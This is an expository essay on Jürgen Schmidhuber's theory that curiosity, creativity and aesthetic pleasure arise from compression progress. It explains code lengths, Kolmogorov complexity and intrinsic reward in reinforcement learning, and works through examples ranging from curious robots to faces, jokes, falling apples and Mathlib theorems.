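# Compression progress as a theory of curiosity, creativity and intrinsic motivation

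## Prediction, compression and reward: the background

Compression progress is a theory of curiosity. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on versions of it since 1990 and gave it a general form in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). On his account, a learner finds something interesting as long as it keeps discovering shorter ways to describe what it has seen, and loses interest once the description stops shrinking. Schmidhuber wants to build machines with this drive. He also argues that people already have it, and that it explains much of art, humor and science. The theory draws on information theory for a way to measure the length of a description, and on reinforcement learning for a way to shape behavior through reward.

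### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A code that records a series of events in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events. In 1948, Claude Shannon worked out how short the codewords can be on average. In the best code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is called the event's code length. Halving the probability adds one bit.

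Encoding one toss of a fair coin takes 1 bit, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, someone who knows this needs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, for heads and about 3.32 bits for tails. Tails comes up only one time in ten, so the average is about 0.47 bits per toss, and a thousand tosses take roughly 469 bits. Someone who wrongly believes this coin is fair needs 1,000 bits. Someone who expects 90% heads from a fair coin needs about 1,737 bits for a thousand tosses, compared with 1,000 for someone who treats heads and tails as equally likely.

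An encoder can't write 0.15 of a binary digit, so it encodes the whole sequence at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, which is called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, it divides the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities and keeps the part that matches the actual outcome. For the biased coin, a first head keeps 0 to 0.9 and a second head keeps 0 to 0.81. If a tail follows, the encoder keeps 0.729 to 0.81, whose width of 0.081 is the product of the three probabilities. Any number inside that last interval identifies the sequence, and specifying a number in a narrower interval takes more binary digits. The total stays within two bits of the sum of the separate code lengths, even for a very long sequence.

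Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a matching code and every usable code has a matching distribution, so code lengths can be read as probabilities. If events follow some distribution P, no code gives shorter encodings on average than the one built from P. Encoding new data in fewer bits therefore also means predicting it better.

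Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to generate the missing halves of pictures, with noisy results. They also used Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, as a compressor. Chinchilla shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip.

### The shortest program, and what one can use instead

Code length depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence by allowing every model that a computer can run. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data and then halts.

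Grünwald illustrates the idea with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a single line of code can print it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. For any code fixed in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on such a sequence is below one in a million. A third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and a code that exploits the imbalance needs roughly 7,200 bits.

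Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. For short data, though, this constant can dominate the complexity.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. A real compressor therefore gives only an upper bound on complexity, and no general procedure can establish that a given description is the shortest. Schmidhuber treats Kolmogorov complexity as the ultimate limit and builds his theory on limited compressors, which can improve. A perfect compressor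 would make no progress on a fixed stock of data, so by his theory it would find none of that data interesting.

Practical work scales the idea down. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, considers only some manageable class of models and picks the model H that gives the smallest total for the data D:

L(H) + L(D|H)

A two-part code describes the model in L(H) bits, then the data given the model in L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) bits. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to n points. A polynomial of degree n−1 can pass through every point, leaving no errors to record, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors. A curve of intermediate complexity usually gives the smallest total, and it also tends to fit new points better.

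The same applies to the biased coin. Suppose stating the bias takes 5 bits. Over a thousand tosses with 900 heads, knowing the bias saves 531 bits, a net saving of 526. If there are only ten tosses, nine of them heads, it saves 5.3 bits, so the learner gains just 0.3 bits by noticing the pattern.

L(H) is hard to define because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. It is also very large for large neural networks. When Delétang and colleagues count Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, the compressed Wikipedia grows from 8.3% of the original size to 14,008%. They mention an alternative, prequential coding, that leaves the parameters out. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and train it on each piece of data just after coding it, so the message need contain only the training program and the coded data. Large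 networks compress much better by this measure. Anyone who wants to reward an agent for compression has to choose between these two measures.

### Reward from outside and from inside

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns from reward what to do. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action according to a rule, its policy. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function scores what happened. Murphy (2024) defines the goal in *Reinforcement Learning* as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ the action. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and shift toward those that led to more reward. In a curious agent of Schmidhuber's kind, the controller learns to choose actions this way, while another part, the compressor,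 learns to predict or encode the history of observations.

Extrinsic reward comes from the environment or a designer: points in a game, say, or a signal that a robot has finished its task. Intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own learning or experience. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Harry Harlow, who observed in 1950 that monkeys would work at complex puzzles with no outside incentive. Many systems simply add the two. In the notation of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the total at step t is

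rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

where e marks the extrinsic part, i the intrinsic part, and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Methods differ mainly in how they define rⁱ.

The practical case for an inner drive comes from tasks where rewards are rare. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) gives a simple example, which can be pictured as a corridor with a reward only at the far end. At each step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the attempt. An agent that has never received a reward has no reason to prefer either action, so it guesses. If the corridor takes 20 correct moves, the agent will need about a million attempts on average to reach the reward. At 40 moves, it will need about a trillion. If the agent also receives a small intrinsic reward for each unfamiliar spot it reaches, a sensible learner can master the corridor one step at a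 time, and the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the corridor's length.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that an agent choosing only immediately informative actions can also take exponentially long to learn, because the route to an informative place may lead through steps from which it learns nothing. The controller therefore has to plan for what it expects to learn later.

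Rare reward is still a problem for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in software repositories. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same bug and reinforces the better ones, so a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 when the run stopped at step 146. The run had other handicaps, including a training set of only about 280 bugs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes remedies for this kind of failure that include intrinsic rewards for novel lines of reasoning and curricula that start from easier problems.

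Schmidhuber argues that an agent with a fixed amount of computation saves time if its curiosity is built in. He raises the objection himself that if curiosity is useful, a sufficiently general reinforcement learner will discover this without help, and replies that fully general methods can be enormously slow. His argument assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with the future, and he acknowledges that he is ignoring cases in which curiosity does harm.

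### What learning can remove and what it cannot

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give even odds in both cases, so each answer takes one bit to encode. Once they have looked the word up, its meaning takes no more bits, but the thousandth toss of a fair coin still takes as many as the first. Uncertainty about the word is called epistemic because it can be reduced, while uncertainty about the toss is called aleatoric because it can't. An agent that is rewarded for surprise and confuses the two may watch a screen of static forever, a failure that researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

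The line between the two kinds depends partly on what the observer can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with the coin, whose fall becomes predictable to someone who knows its full physical state.

How far an observer can compress data also depends on its computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a small secret seed into a long stream of digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the stream is tiny, since the program and the seed reproduce all of it. Yet if such generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, no observer with a feasible amount of computing time can tell the stream from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for these observers nearly every bit counts as random and there is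 almost no structure to learn. A real compressor will therefore fail to shorten the stream, despite its short description.

Whether a learner can reduce its uncertainty also depends on what it can observe. Young (2026) proves a result about this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, which can be illustrated with two rooms. In one room, someone tosses a fair coin forever. In the other, a lamp is either on or off, with even odds, and never changes. An observer who stays in the first room remains one full bit uncertain about the lamp, however many tosses they watch. This uncertainty is ignorance by any sensible standard, and one look into the second room would remove all of it. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the uncertainty together with the ways of gathering data available to the learner. A passive learner may be unable to reduce its uncertainty, but an agent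 that chooses its own observations can look into the second room if something in its reward gives it a reason to.

Researchers disagree about what an intrinsically motivated agent should be rewarded for. Schmidhuber proposes compression progress, the number of bits saved in storing the agent's history when a better compressor replaces the old one. Some researchers instead reward information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Others reward prediction error, novelty, or progress on goals, which requires the agent to get better at doing things as well as predicting them. Some agents invent their own problems, and some systems rely on human judgments of what is interesting. The disagreements concern four questions. Can an agent foresee where it will make progress before it has made any? Can it collect the reward without learning about the world?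 Do human curiosity and the human sense of beauty work as Schmidhuber's theory predicts? And what would a capable agent do if it had such a drive and the means to act on it?

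## Schmidhuber's proposal: reward the bits saved

Schmidhuber states his proposal as four instructions for building an agent. The agent should store everything it does and observes. It should spend part of its computing time compressing that record. Whenever it finds a way to store the record in fewer bits, it should get a reward proportional to the bits saved. Its controller should use reinforcement learning to find the actions that earn the most of this reward over time.

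The first instruction requires a lot of storage. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" because the agent has no other basis for knowing anything about the world, and he estimates that even a human brain has room for it. A lifetime lasts about 3 billion seconds. If the brain has 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and half of those synapses store raw data at 6 bits each, the brain can store about 100,000 bits for every second of life, roughly the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution. This calculation estimates capacity and is not evidence that brains keep such a record.

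Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates the fourth instruction with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box holds noise. Since only red boxes bring reward, the controller only needs to learn to open the next unopened red box. It can therefore learn from past rewards to seek out things it has never seen.

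Work on language-model agents still describes the approach in similar terms. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four defining features of computational curiosity: a predictive model, updates to it during interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward, but not storage of the whole history.

### Scoring two compressors on one history

Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store a history h. At step t the agent has the compressor p(t). A further observation extends the history to h(≤t+1), and learning turns the compressor into p(t+1). The intrinsic reward is

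r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Schmidhuber stresses that the old and improved compressors must be compared on the same data. Suppose the old compressor stores the earlier history in 800 bits and would need another 100 for the new observation, while the improved compressor stores everything in 850. The reward is 900 − 850, or 50 bits. If the agent instead compared its old total of 800 with its new total of 850, it would be penalized 50 bits despite having learned something, because it now has more to store. Comparing bits per observation would not solve the problem, because an agent could lower its average by sitting in the dark. When both compressors encode the same history, only a change in the compressor can change the reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the same reason for the rule, which is that the difference then measures the effect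 of the update.

A cheaper version scores only the latest observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes it as

rₜ = log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θₜ) − log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the new state, aₜ₋₁ the action that led to it, and θ the model before and after learning from it. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits saved on that one event. Even here the agent has to go back and score something it has already seen. That is an obstacle for in-context learners, which learn from the material in their input while their weights stay the same. The paper shows that their prediction errors cannot supply this reward in general environments.

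In Schmidhuber's full scheme, the controller and the compressor run side by side, each at its own pace. The controller uses the history to choose an action, receives an observation, checks whether the compressor has sent any reward, and updates its policy. If no reward has come, it records a zero and carries on. Meanwhile the compressor repeats a slower cycle:

1. It saves a copy of its current version and marks the history up to that moment.
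2. It counts the bits that the saved copy needs for the marked history.
3. A learning algorithm works through the marked history to produce a new and, with luck, better version.
4. It counts the bits that the new version needs for the same marked history.
5. It sends the difference to the controller as reward.

The middle steps can take a long time, and Schmidhuber suggests that the agent might do part of the work during "sleep". The agent can earn reward either by gathering new data and then learning to compress them, or by finding a better way to compress the data it already has.

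### What counts as a shorter description

The simplest measure of compression is l(p), the length in bits of a program p that reproduces the whole history. As in a two-part code, this length includes the exceptions as well as the rules, so merely memorizing the history saves nothing. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a three-dimensional simulation of the agent's surroundings. Its total length is the number of bits needed to specify all the polygons and surface textures, plus the bits needed to correct the simulation's errors. Adding a polygon reduces the total if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves in corrections.

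His second measure adds a charge for time:

l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Here τ is the time the program takes to compute the history. Halving that time is worth as much as saving one bit, so a program that is 10 bits shorter but runs 1,024 times as long is no improvement. If only length counts, a very short program that runs for years scores well, although it would be useless for deciding what to do next. The agent also gets no reward just for finding a faster way to compute the same thing. If runtime counts too, the agent gets one bit of reward each time it halves the program's runtime.

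Neither measure penalizes the effort of learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adopts Schmidhuber's reward and combines it with several penalties, including one for the computation the agent uses to deliberate and learn.

### Three streams of a thousand bits

Suppose an agent has stored three streams of 1,000 bits each. The first alternates between 0 and 1, and the agent already knows this. The second comes from coin tosses. The third consists of a 20-bit block repeated 50 times, which the agent has not yet noticed. Once it notices the repetition, it can store just the 20-bit block and an instruction to repeat it, which might take another 20 bits.

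| Stream | Bits before the discovery | Bits after it | Reward at the discovery | Reward later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, already learned | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated block, not yet noticed | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for short codes would keep choosing the first stream, and one rewarded for prediction error would keep choosing the second. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) imagines an agent making each mistake. One always stays in the dark, and the other sits in front of a screen of white noise. Neither can improve its compressor, so neither earns any reward under his rule.

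The agent earns the 960 bits of reward from the third stream only once. If it finds the pattern in two stages, shortening the code from 1,000 bits to 600 and then to 40, it earns 400 and then 560, the same total. On a fixed history, the rewards always add up to the first code length minus the last. Another thousand bits of the same block would earn the agent almost nothing, because its existing compressor could already store them by changing the number of repeats.

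Whether the third stream yields any reward depends on the agent. A compressor that can't detect repeats 20 bits apart will treat it like the coin tosses. Schmidhuber therefore defines interestingness relative to a particular observer at a particular time, and he builds his account of art and beauty on that definition.

### Progress without learning

New data can also make old data cheaper to store when the compressor itself learns nothing. An ordinary file compressor will usually need fewer bits for two articles about big cats together than for the two separately, because they share words and phrases. Schaul, Pape and colleagues, in *Coherence Progress*, turn this into a measure of interest that works with any fixed compressor. For two sets of data a and b, the saving is

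l(a) + l(b) − l(a ∪ b)

where l is now the compressed length. The average saving over many ways of dividing a history in two is the history's coherence. Coherence progress is the amount by which this average rises when a new observation joins the history.

Schaul and colleagues consider an incompressible string of n bits that repeats. If the history already holds t copies, the next copy adds 2⁻ᵗn bits of coherence. For a 1,000-bit string, the second copy adds 500 bits, the third 250 and the fourth 125. A random string unrelated to the history adds about zero.

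Schaul and colleagues also tried the measure on the 50 longest Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from "Human", their program picked whichever article would add the most coherence, choosing "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard". It never picked an empty article, a scrambled one or a repeat, though all three were available. They think such rankings are arguably on a par with human judgments, but they collected no human ratings and leave that test to future work.

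More varied material takes longer to become interesting by this measure. In *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues compare observations that share about 80% of their content, as individual stones might, with observations that share about 10%, as different planets might. For the stones, coherence progress starts high but is low after about 15 observations. For the planets, it becomes substantial only after about 20 observations and then stays fairly high for a long time.

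Schaul and colleagues present coherence progress as one component of compression progress. The other is learning progress, the saving from a change in the compressor itself. An ideal compressor can make no learning progress, but it can still make coherence progress from new observations. Coherence progress does not, however, reward an agent for thinking through old data and understanding them better.

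### From errors to bets, 1990 to 1997

Schmidhuber built several curious agents before he worked out the compression formula, and he treats most of them as approximations to it. The first, from 1990, used two recurrent neural networks, which can carry a memory of earlier inputs. One predicted what the agent would sense next. The other chose actions, and part of its reward was proportional to the first network's errors. This design relied on large errors being a sign that there was something to learn. Schmidhuber soon recognized that this made the agent vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, and that a pattern too hard for the predictor to learn could trap the agent in the same way.

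In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the predictor's error to its improvement. In one version, an extra network estimated how reliable the predictor was, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate. In another, the extra network learned to predict how much learning would change the predictor. Noise changes a predictor in opposing directions, and these changes cancel in the long run. The extra network can learn this, so noise stops producing reward. However, the 1991 predictor was less powerful than the earlier recurrent one. The design also required the controller's current input to contain everything relevant to its next choice, which is rarely the case for a robot.

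Both versions measured error as a squared difference, which is crude when the same action can have several outcomes. The 1995 agent, which Schmidhuber built with two colleagues, instead learned the probabilities of those outcomes. Its reward was information gain, the divergence between its probability estimates before and after an observation. Schmidhuber interprets this as another measure of bits saved. But such a learner finds only statistical regularities. A short program can compute all the digits of π, yet they look random to this learner because each digit appears about as often as the others and the preceding few don't help predict the next.

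To discover such a program, an agent has to search among programs, and the 1997 system did this through a betting game. Schmidhuber calls its two players the left brain and the right brain. Each can write programs in a universal programming language. One player proposes an experiment, which is itself a program, and bets on its outcome. The other can decline the bet or accept it by predicting a different outcome. If it accepts, the system runs the experiment and the loser gives its stake to the winner. A player can therefore profit from a regularity it has learned until its opponent learns it too, but neither player has an edge in predicting a coin toss.

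Every computation in this game takes time and so lowers a player's earnings per unit of time. The reward therefore accounts for the time learning takes, which the earlier designs ignored. The baseline is what the opponent already knows instead of the old compressor, and the players do not count the bits in their history.

Schmidhuber reports that the 1991, 1995 and 1997 designs all sped up the collection of external reward in experiments.

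### Why build the drive in?

Theorists have described agents general enough to discover when curiosity is useful. Marcus Hutter's AIXI considers every computable way the world might respond to its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but it would need unlimited computing time. Hutter also devised a computable variant whose running time is asymptotically optimal. This standard ignores constant factors, so a method that takes a trillion times as long as the best one on every problem still counts as optimal. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine can rewrite its code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

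Schmidhuber also uses AIXI as a standard for his own theory. An AIXI agent rewarded only for compression progress would be as curious as any agent with the same compressor could be. Nobody can build AIXI, so for an agent limited to, say, 10 trillion operations per second, he prefers to build in the curiosity drive.

In 2008, Schmidhuber set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", but two years later he conceded that one can always design an environment in which a built-in preference for regularities makes the agent do worse. For example, the only pattern left to learn might be in a room whose door locks behind the agent. Whether the drive is worth building in therefore depends on how common such traps are in the environments the agent will actually meet, and no theorem about universal agents settles that.

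### Putting it into practice

None of the agents from the 1990s computed the reward formula exactly. Scoring a compressor on a history of a million steps takes a million predictions, and scoring the newest compressor after every step of that history takes about 500 billion in total. Schmidhuber says that the early systems used only parts of the history, which kept the work per step constant however long the agent ran. One of the open questions he listed in 2008 was when an agent can measure its progress accurately without frequent tests on the whole history.

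The reward may also arrive long after the action that caused it. The controller may have taken thousands of other actions by the time the compressor finishes its cycle, so it has to learn which action led to the reward. Schmidhuber suggests adding a signal to the controller's input that marks when an evaluation begins. This can help, but the controller still has to learn how to use the signal.

The reward also changes as the agent learns. A part of the world may bring in little reward at first, then much more once the agent begins to see a pattern, and finally none. Graziano and colleagues point out that this reward isn't a function of the state of the agent and its environment alone, because it depends on how well the agent's model already predicts. Standard reinforcement learning methods aren't guaranteed to find the best behavior under these conditions. The 1991 agent handled this in its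 toy world by continually revising its estimates from recent experience, at a rate Schmidhuber had set by hand.

Kompella, Stollenga and colleagues (2015) tried a related method on a real humanoid robot, the iCub, in *Continual Curiosity-Driven Skill Acquisition from High-Dimensional Video Inputs for Humanoid Robots*. They placed it at a table with a plastic cup within reach. The robot received small gray-scale images from its two cameras and could not recognize the cup or its own hand. It could move the hand around a grid of 50 positions and open or close it.

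The robot learned slowly changing features from the video. The cup's position is one such feature, because the cup stays upright for a while and then on its side for a while, even though the pixels change constantly as the arm and head move. The robot earned curiosity reward as its error in learning a feature fell. When the error was low enough, it stored the feature, learned actions that would change it, and got no further reward for watching the same thing.

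The robot first learned to topple the cup. Building on that, it discovered how to grasp the cup and succeeded in 77 of 91 attempts, with most of the failures near the beginning. Kompella and colleagues then offered an external reward for picking up the cup and dropping it at one of five positions. They calculate that an agent exploring at random would manage this about once in 100,000 trials. The robot learned to do it by grasping the cup first and exploring from there.

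It is harder to say how much of this success is due to learning progress. The robot did not count bits, and it learned features without storing past images. Falling error determined which video stream it kept learning from. But the exploration rule that led it to grasp the cup so often also rewarded high error, much as the 1990 agent's reward did, and the robot learned its finished skills from another reward, for large changes in the feature. The robot also had human help. It started with a ready-made map of poses for its 41 joints, and an experimenter kept putting the cup back. Kompella and colleagues say that without the experimenter, it might have learned to push the cup instead.

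Graziano and colleagues proposed sending such a robot into space, where signals from Earth take too long for people to steer a probe from moment to moment. They imagine a rover that records the temperature once a minute. It soon learns the daily rise and fall and stops earning reward. When it enters a crater, where the temperature follows a different pattern, its model begins to improve again. The reward for this makes it more likely to look for other craters. A crater of the same size and shape earns it little, while one with a different shape earns it more, and this continues until the rover can predict the temperatures in any crater. At the time, nobody had combined compression progress with practical reinforcement learning in a real-world robot. Graziano and colleagues saw two obstacles. Compressors worked mostly on particular kinds of data, such as text or images, and reinforcement learning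 was typically limited to small, simple tasks.

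## The claim that beauty, art, jokes and science share one drive

Schmidhuber thinks that someone choosing a song, a painter at work and a physicist planning an experiment are all looking for data that they can learn to compress. He offers this as a postulate and supports it with examples.

### Beauty and its rate of change

An object is beautiful to an observer, in Schmidhuber's sense, if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, an overview on his website, he defines the beauty of data D for an observer O at time t as a negative code length:

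B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits O needs at time t to encode D)

Interestingness is the change in beauty from one moment to the next:

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

Suppose a listener needs 500 bits to encode a melody at first and 420 after hearing it again. The melody's beauty has risen from −500 to −420, so its interestingness is 80. If the code eventually settles at 300 bits, the melody is as beautiful as it will ever be to this listener, but it is no longer interesting. When the data D is the observer's whole history, the interestingness I is the compression-progress reward.

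In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber wrote that beauty is proportional to the number of bits needed to encode an observation, which would make white noise more beautiful than any painting. His examples in the same paper show he meant that beauty increases as the number of bits falls.

Even with the sign restored, a blank canvas has a shorter description than any painting, so it would rank as more beautiful. Schmidhuber avoids this result by ranking only patterns that the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces. He gives no rule for deciding what is comparable, so the observer makes part of the aesthetic judgment before comparing description lengths.

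### Faces and drawings

Someone who has seen many faces can save bits by remembering a prototype and storing only how each new face differs from it. A face close to the prototype takes few bits to store, which makes it beautiful by the definition. Schmidhuber argues that many people prefer faces similar to their own because seeing themselves in the mirror every day shifts their prototype toward their own face.

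Taken alone, this account implies that the average face should be the most beautiful. But *Facial beauty and fractal geometry* (Schmidhuber, 1998) cites evidence that, although people find blended average faces attractive, exaggerating a face's deviations from the average can make it more attractive still. Schmidhuber also reports that a face he designed from simple geometry was more attractive than either kind.

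To construct that face, Schmidhuber divided the sides of a square into 16 equal intervals and connected some of the division points. This gave him three overlapping grids, with lines at slopes of ±1, ±1/8 and ±8. He added finer lines halfway between existing ones and squashed the figure vertically by a sixteenth. The lines and their crossings fix the shapes of the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and outline, but the skin texture has no such short description. He found the scheme only after hundreds of failed attempts.

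A face can take few bits to encode because it is close to a prototype or because it fits a grid. The theory allows for both, since a compressor can exploit any regularity. But predicting which of two faces someone will prefer requires knowing which code that person uses.

The face is an example of a genre that Schmidhuber (1997) introduced in *Low-Complexity Art*. A drawing in this genre must look right and come from a short program, and a typical observer must be able to see that it is simple. The last condition excludes pictures made from pseudorandom digits, which have short programs that nobody can detect by looking.

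One of the drawings shows a butterfly beside a vase with a flower. Schmidhuber starts with a circular frame and centers a second circle of the same size on its leftmost point. Wherever two equal circles touch or cross, he centers two more, one of the same size and one half as large. Every line in the drawing is an arc of one of these circles and ends where circles meet. The drawing is compressible because it uses a few fairly large circles, which take fewer bits to pick out than the more numerous small ones. Schmidhuber says most people quickly notice that the curves fit together but few can state the rule, and that those who learn it tend to appreciate the drawing more.

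### Songs, jokes and juggling

Schmidhuber argues that nobody wants to hear a song they have just heard ten times in a row, because it has become too predictable. A song with an entirely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality is no better, because the listener can't find a pattern in it. The best choice is a song with some unexpected harmonies or beats that is still familiar enough for the listener to pick up the new pattern quickly, though it too will eventually become boring.

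Which patterns are learnable depends on the listener. Schmidhuber suggests that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear. The frequencies of successive notes often don't form ratios of very small whole numbers, as they do in an octave (2:1) or a fifth (3:2). People who have studied the method tend to like the music more. He takes this as support for the theory, but the support is weak because people who like twelve-tone music are also more likely to study it.

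Schmidhuber's example of a joke is the statement that the "Four Big F's" drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The theory's explanation can be illustrated with invented numbers. A reader who expects a fourth F gives "mating" one chance in a thousand, so the word takes about 10 bits to encode. The reader then realizes that it is a polite substitute for the expected word. A compressor that has learned this connection might need only 3 bits, and the 7 bits saved are the reward. If the list had ended with "teapot", the reader would have been just as surprised but would have had nothing to learn, and so no bits to save. The expected word would have taken almost no bits to encode from the start, leaving little to save. Schmidhuber objects that earlier theories of humor include the surprise but leave out the learning.

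Schmidhuber thinks comedians and many artists combine familiar ideas that can be described more briefly together than separately, because of a regularity the audience had not noticed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call this relational compressibility. Either the new item shortens the description of old memories or vice versa. Schaul and colleagues measured the same kind of reduction when they compressed related Wikipedia articles together.

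Schmidhuber also includes the pleasure of learning a skill. He learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, at first for one second, then two, then four. Watching himself in a mirror, he noticed an idiotic grin whenever he improved, and he later saw the same grin on his daughter when she first managed to stand. He had watched other people juggle, but watching himself do it gave him new sensations to learn to predict. A reward for getting better at the task itself would explain the grin equally well, whether or not his predictions improved.

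### Falling apples

In science, one can count the bits. Suppose someone films 100 apples falling from rest and records 20 positions for each, to the nearest millimeter, over a range of about 4 meters. Each position takes 12 bits, so all 2,000 positions take 24,000 bits.

The law of free fall and a value for the strength of gravity might take 300 bits together. Each apple still needs 12 bits for its starting height. The apples won't follow the law exactly, so correcting the errors might take 5 bits per position. Adding a rule for air resistance might take another 100 bits and reduce each correction to 3 bits.

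| Description | Rules | Starting heights | Positions or corrections | Total bits | Bits saved at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 0 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | – |
| Law of free fall | 300 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 11,500 | 12,500 |
| Law plus air resistance | 400 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,600 | 3,900 |

Stating the law takes more bits than it saves until the third apple. By the 101st apple, an observer who knows both rules needs only 72 bits instead of 240, but gets no further reward.

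Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. His main example is Newton's law of gravity. Einstein's general relativity then brought further savings by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions, much as the air-resistance rule does here.

Schmidhuber sees scientists and artists as alike because both try to produce data with regularities that nobody has noticed. Scientists state the regularity formally, but someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of their memories have become easier to compress. The claim is much harder to check for art because nobody else can measure that compression either.

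### Compressible mathematics

Schmidhuber counts pure mathematicians among those who follow the drive. Several recent papers try to define interesting mathematics by how well it compresses.

In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) start from the set of all statements provable from some axioms. A body of theorems compresses this set well if it is short to write down and many provable statements lie only a few steps away from it. A new theorem is useful to the extent that it improves the compression, so an ugly variant of a known theorem adds nothing, and neither does joining many theorems into one long statement. Bengio and Malkin acknowledge that this objective would take too much computation to evaluate directly, and suggest that the number of times other proofs use a theorem may be a good enough substitute.

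*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures entries in Mathlib, a library of about 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems in the formal language Lean. Most entries refer to earlier ones. The typical written length of an entry stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens, however many layers of earlier entries it builds on. Expanding every reference into primitive symbols makes the length roughly double with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues argue that this kind of compression distinguishes the mathematics people value from the far larger body of valid deductions.

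They propose two measures of a theorem's interest: its expanded length divided by its written length, and the length of its proof divided by the length of its statement. The second measure favors long proofs, which seems to conflict with Schmidhuber's remark that mathematicians find beauty in short ones, but a proof and a theorem can be valuable for different reasons. A short theorem with a long proof saves everyone who cites it a lot of work.

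Aksenov and colleagues also show how to get an absurdly high score on the second measure. Their example is a theorem about a formal system, which rules out any derivation of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. For some enormous values of k the theorem is short to write down, because those values have very short definitions, but any proof of it must have a length at least on the order of √k. Few people would find this theorem very interesting, so Aksenov and colleagues suggest also giving credit to entries on which other highly compressed entries depend. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman recommend in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) that AI agents exploring mathematics seek out its compressible regions, since even an agent a billion times faster than a person couldn't deal with a proof a googol symbols long.

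Aksenov and colleagues left the comparison with human judgment for later. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared several measures with the choices of mathematicians, who had marked some theorems in Mathlib as main results, put them on curated lists or given them names. Each test pair has one theorem singled out in this way and one that was not, both from the same subfield. A measure's score is how often it ranks the singled-out theorem higher, and guessing would score 50%.

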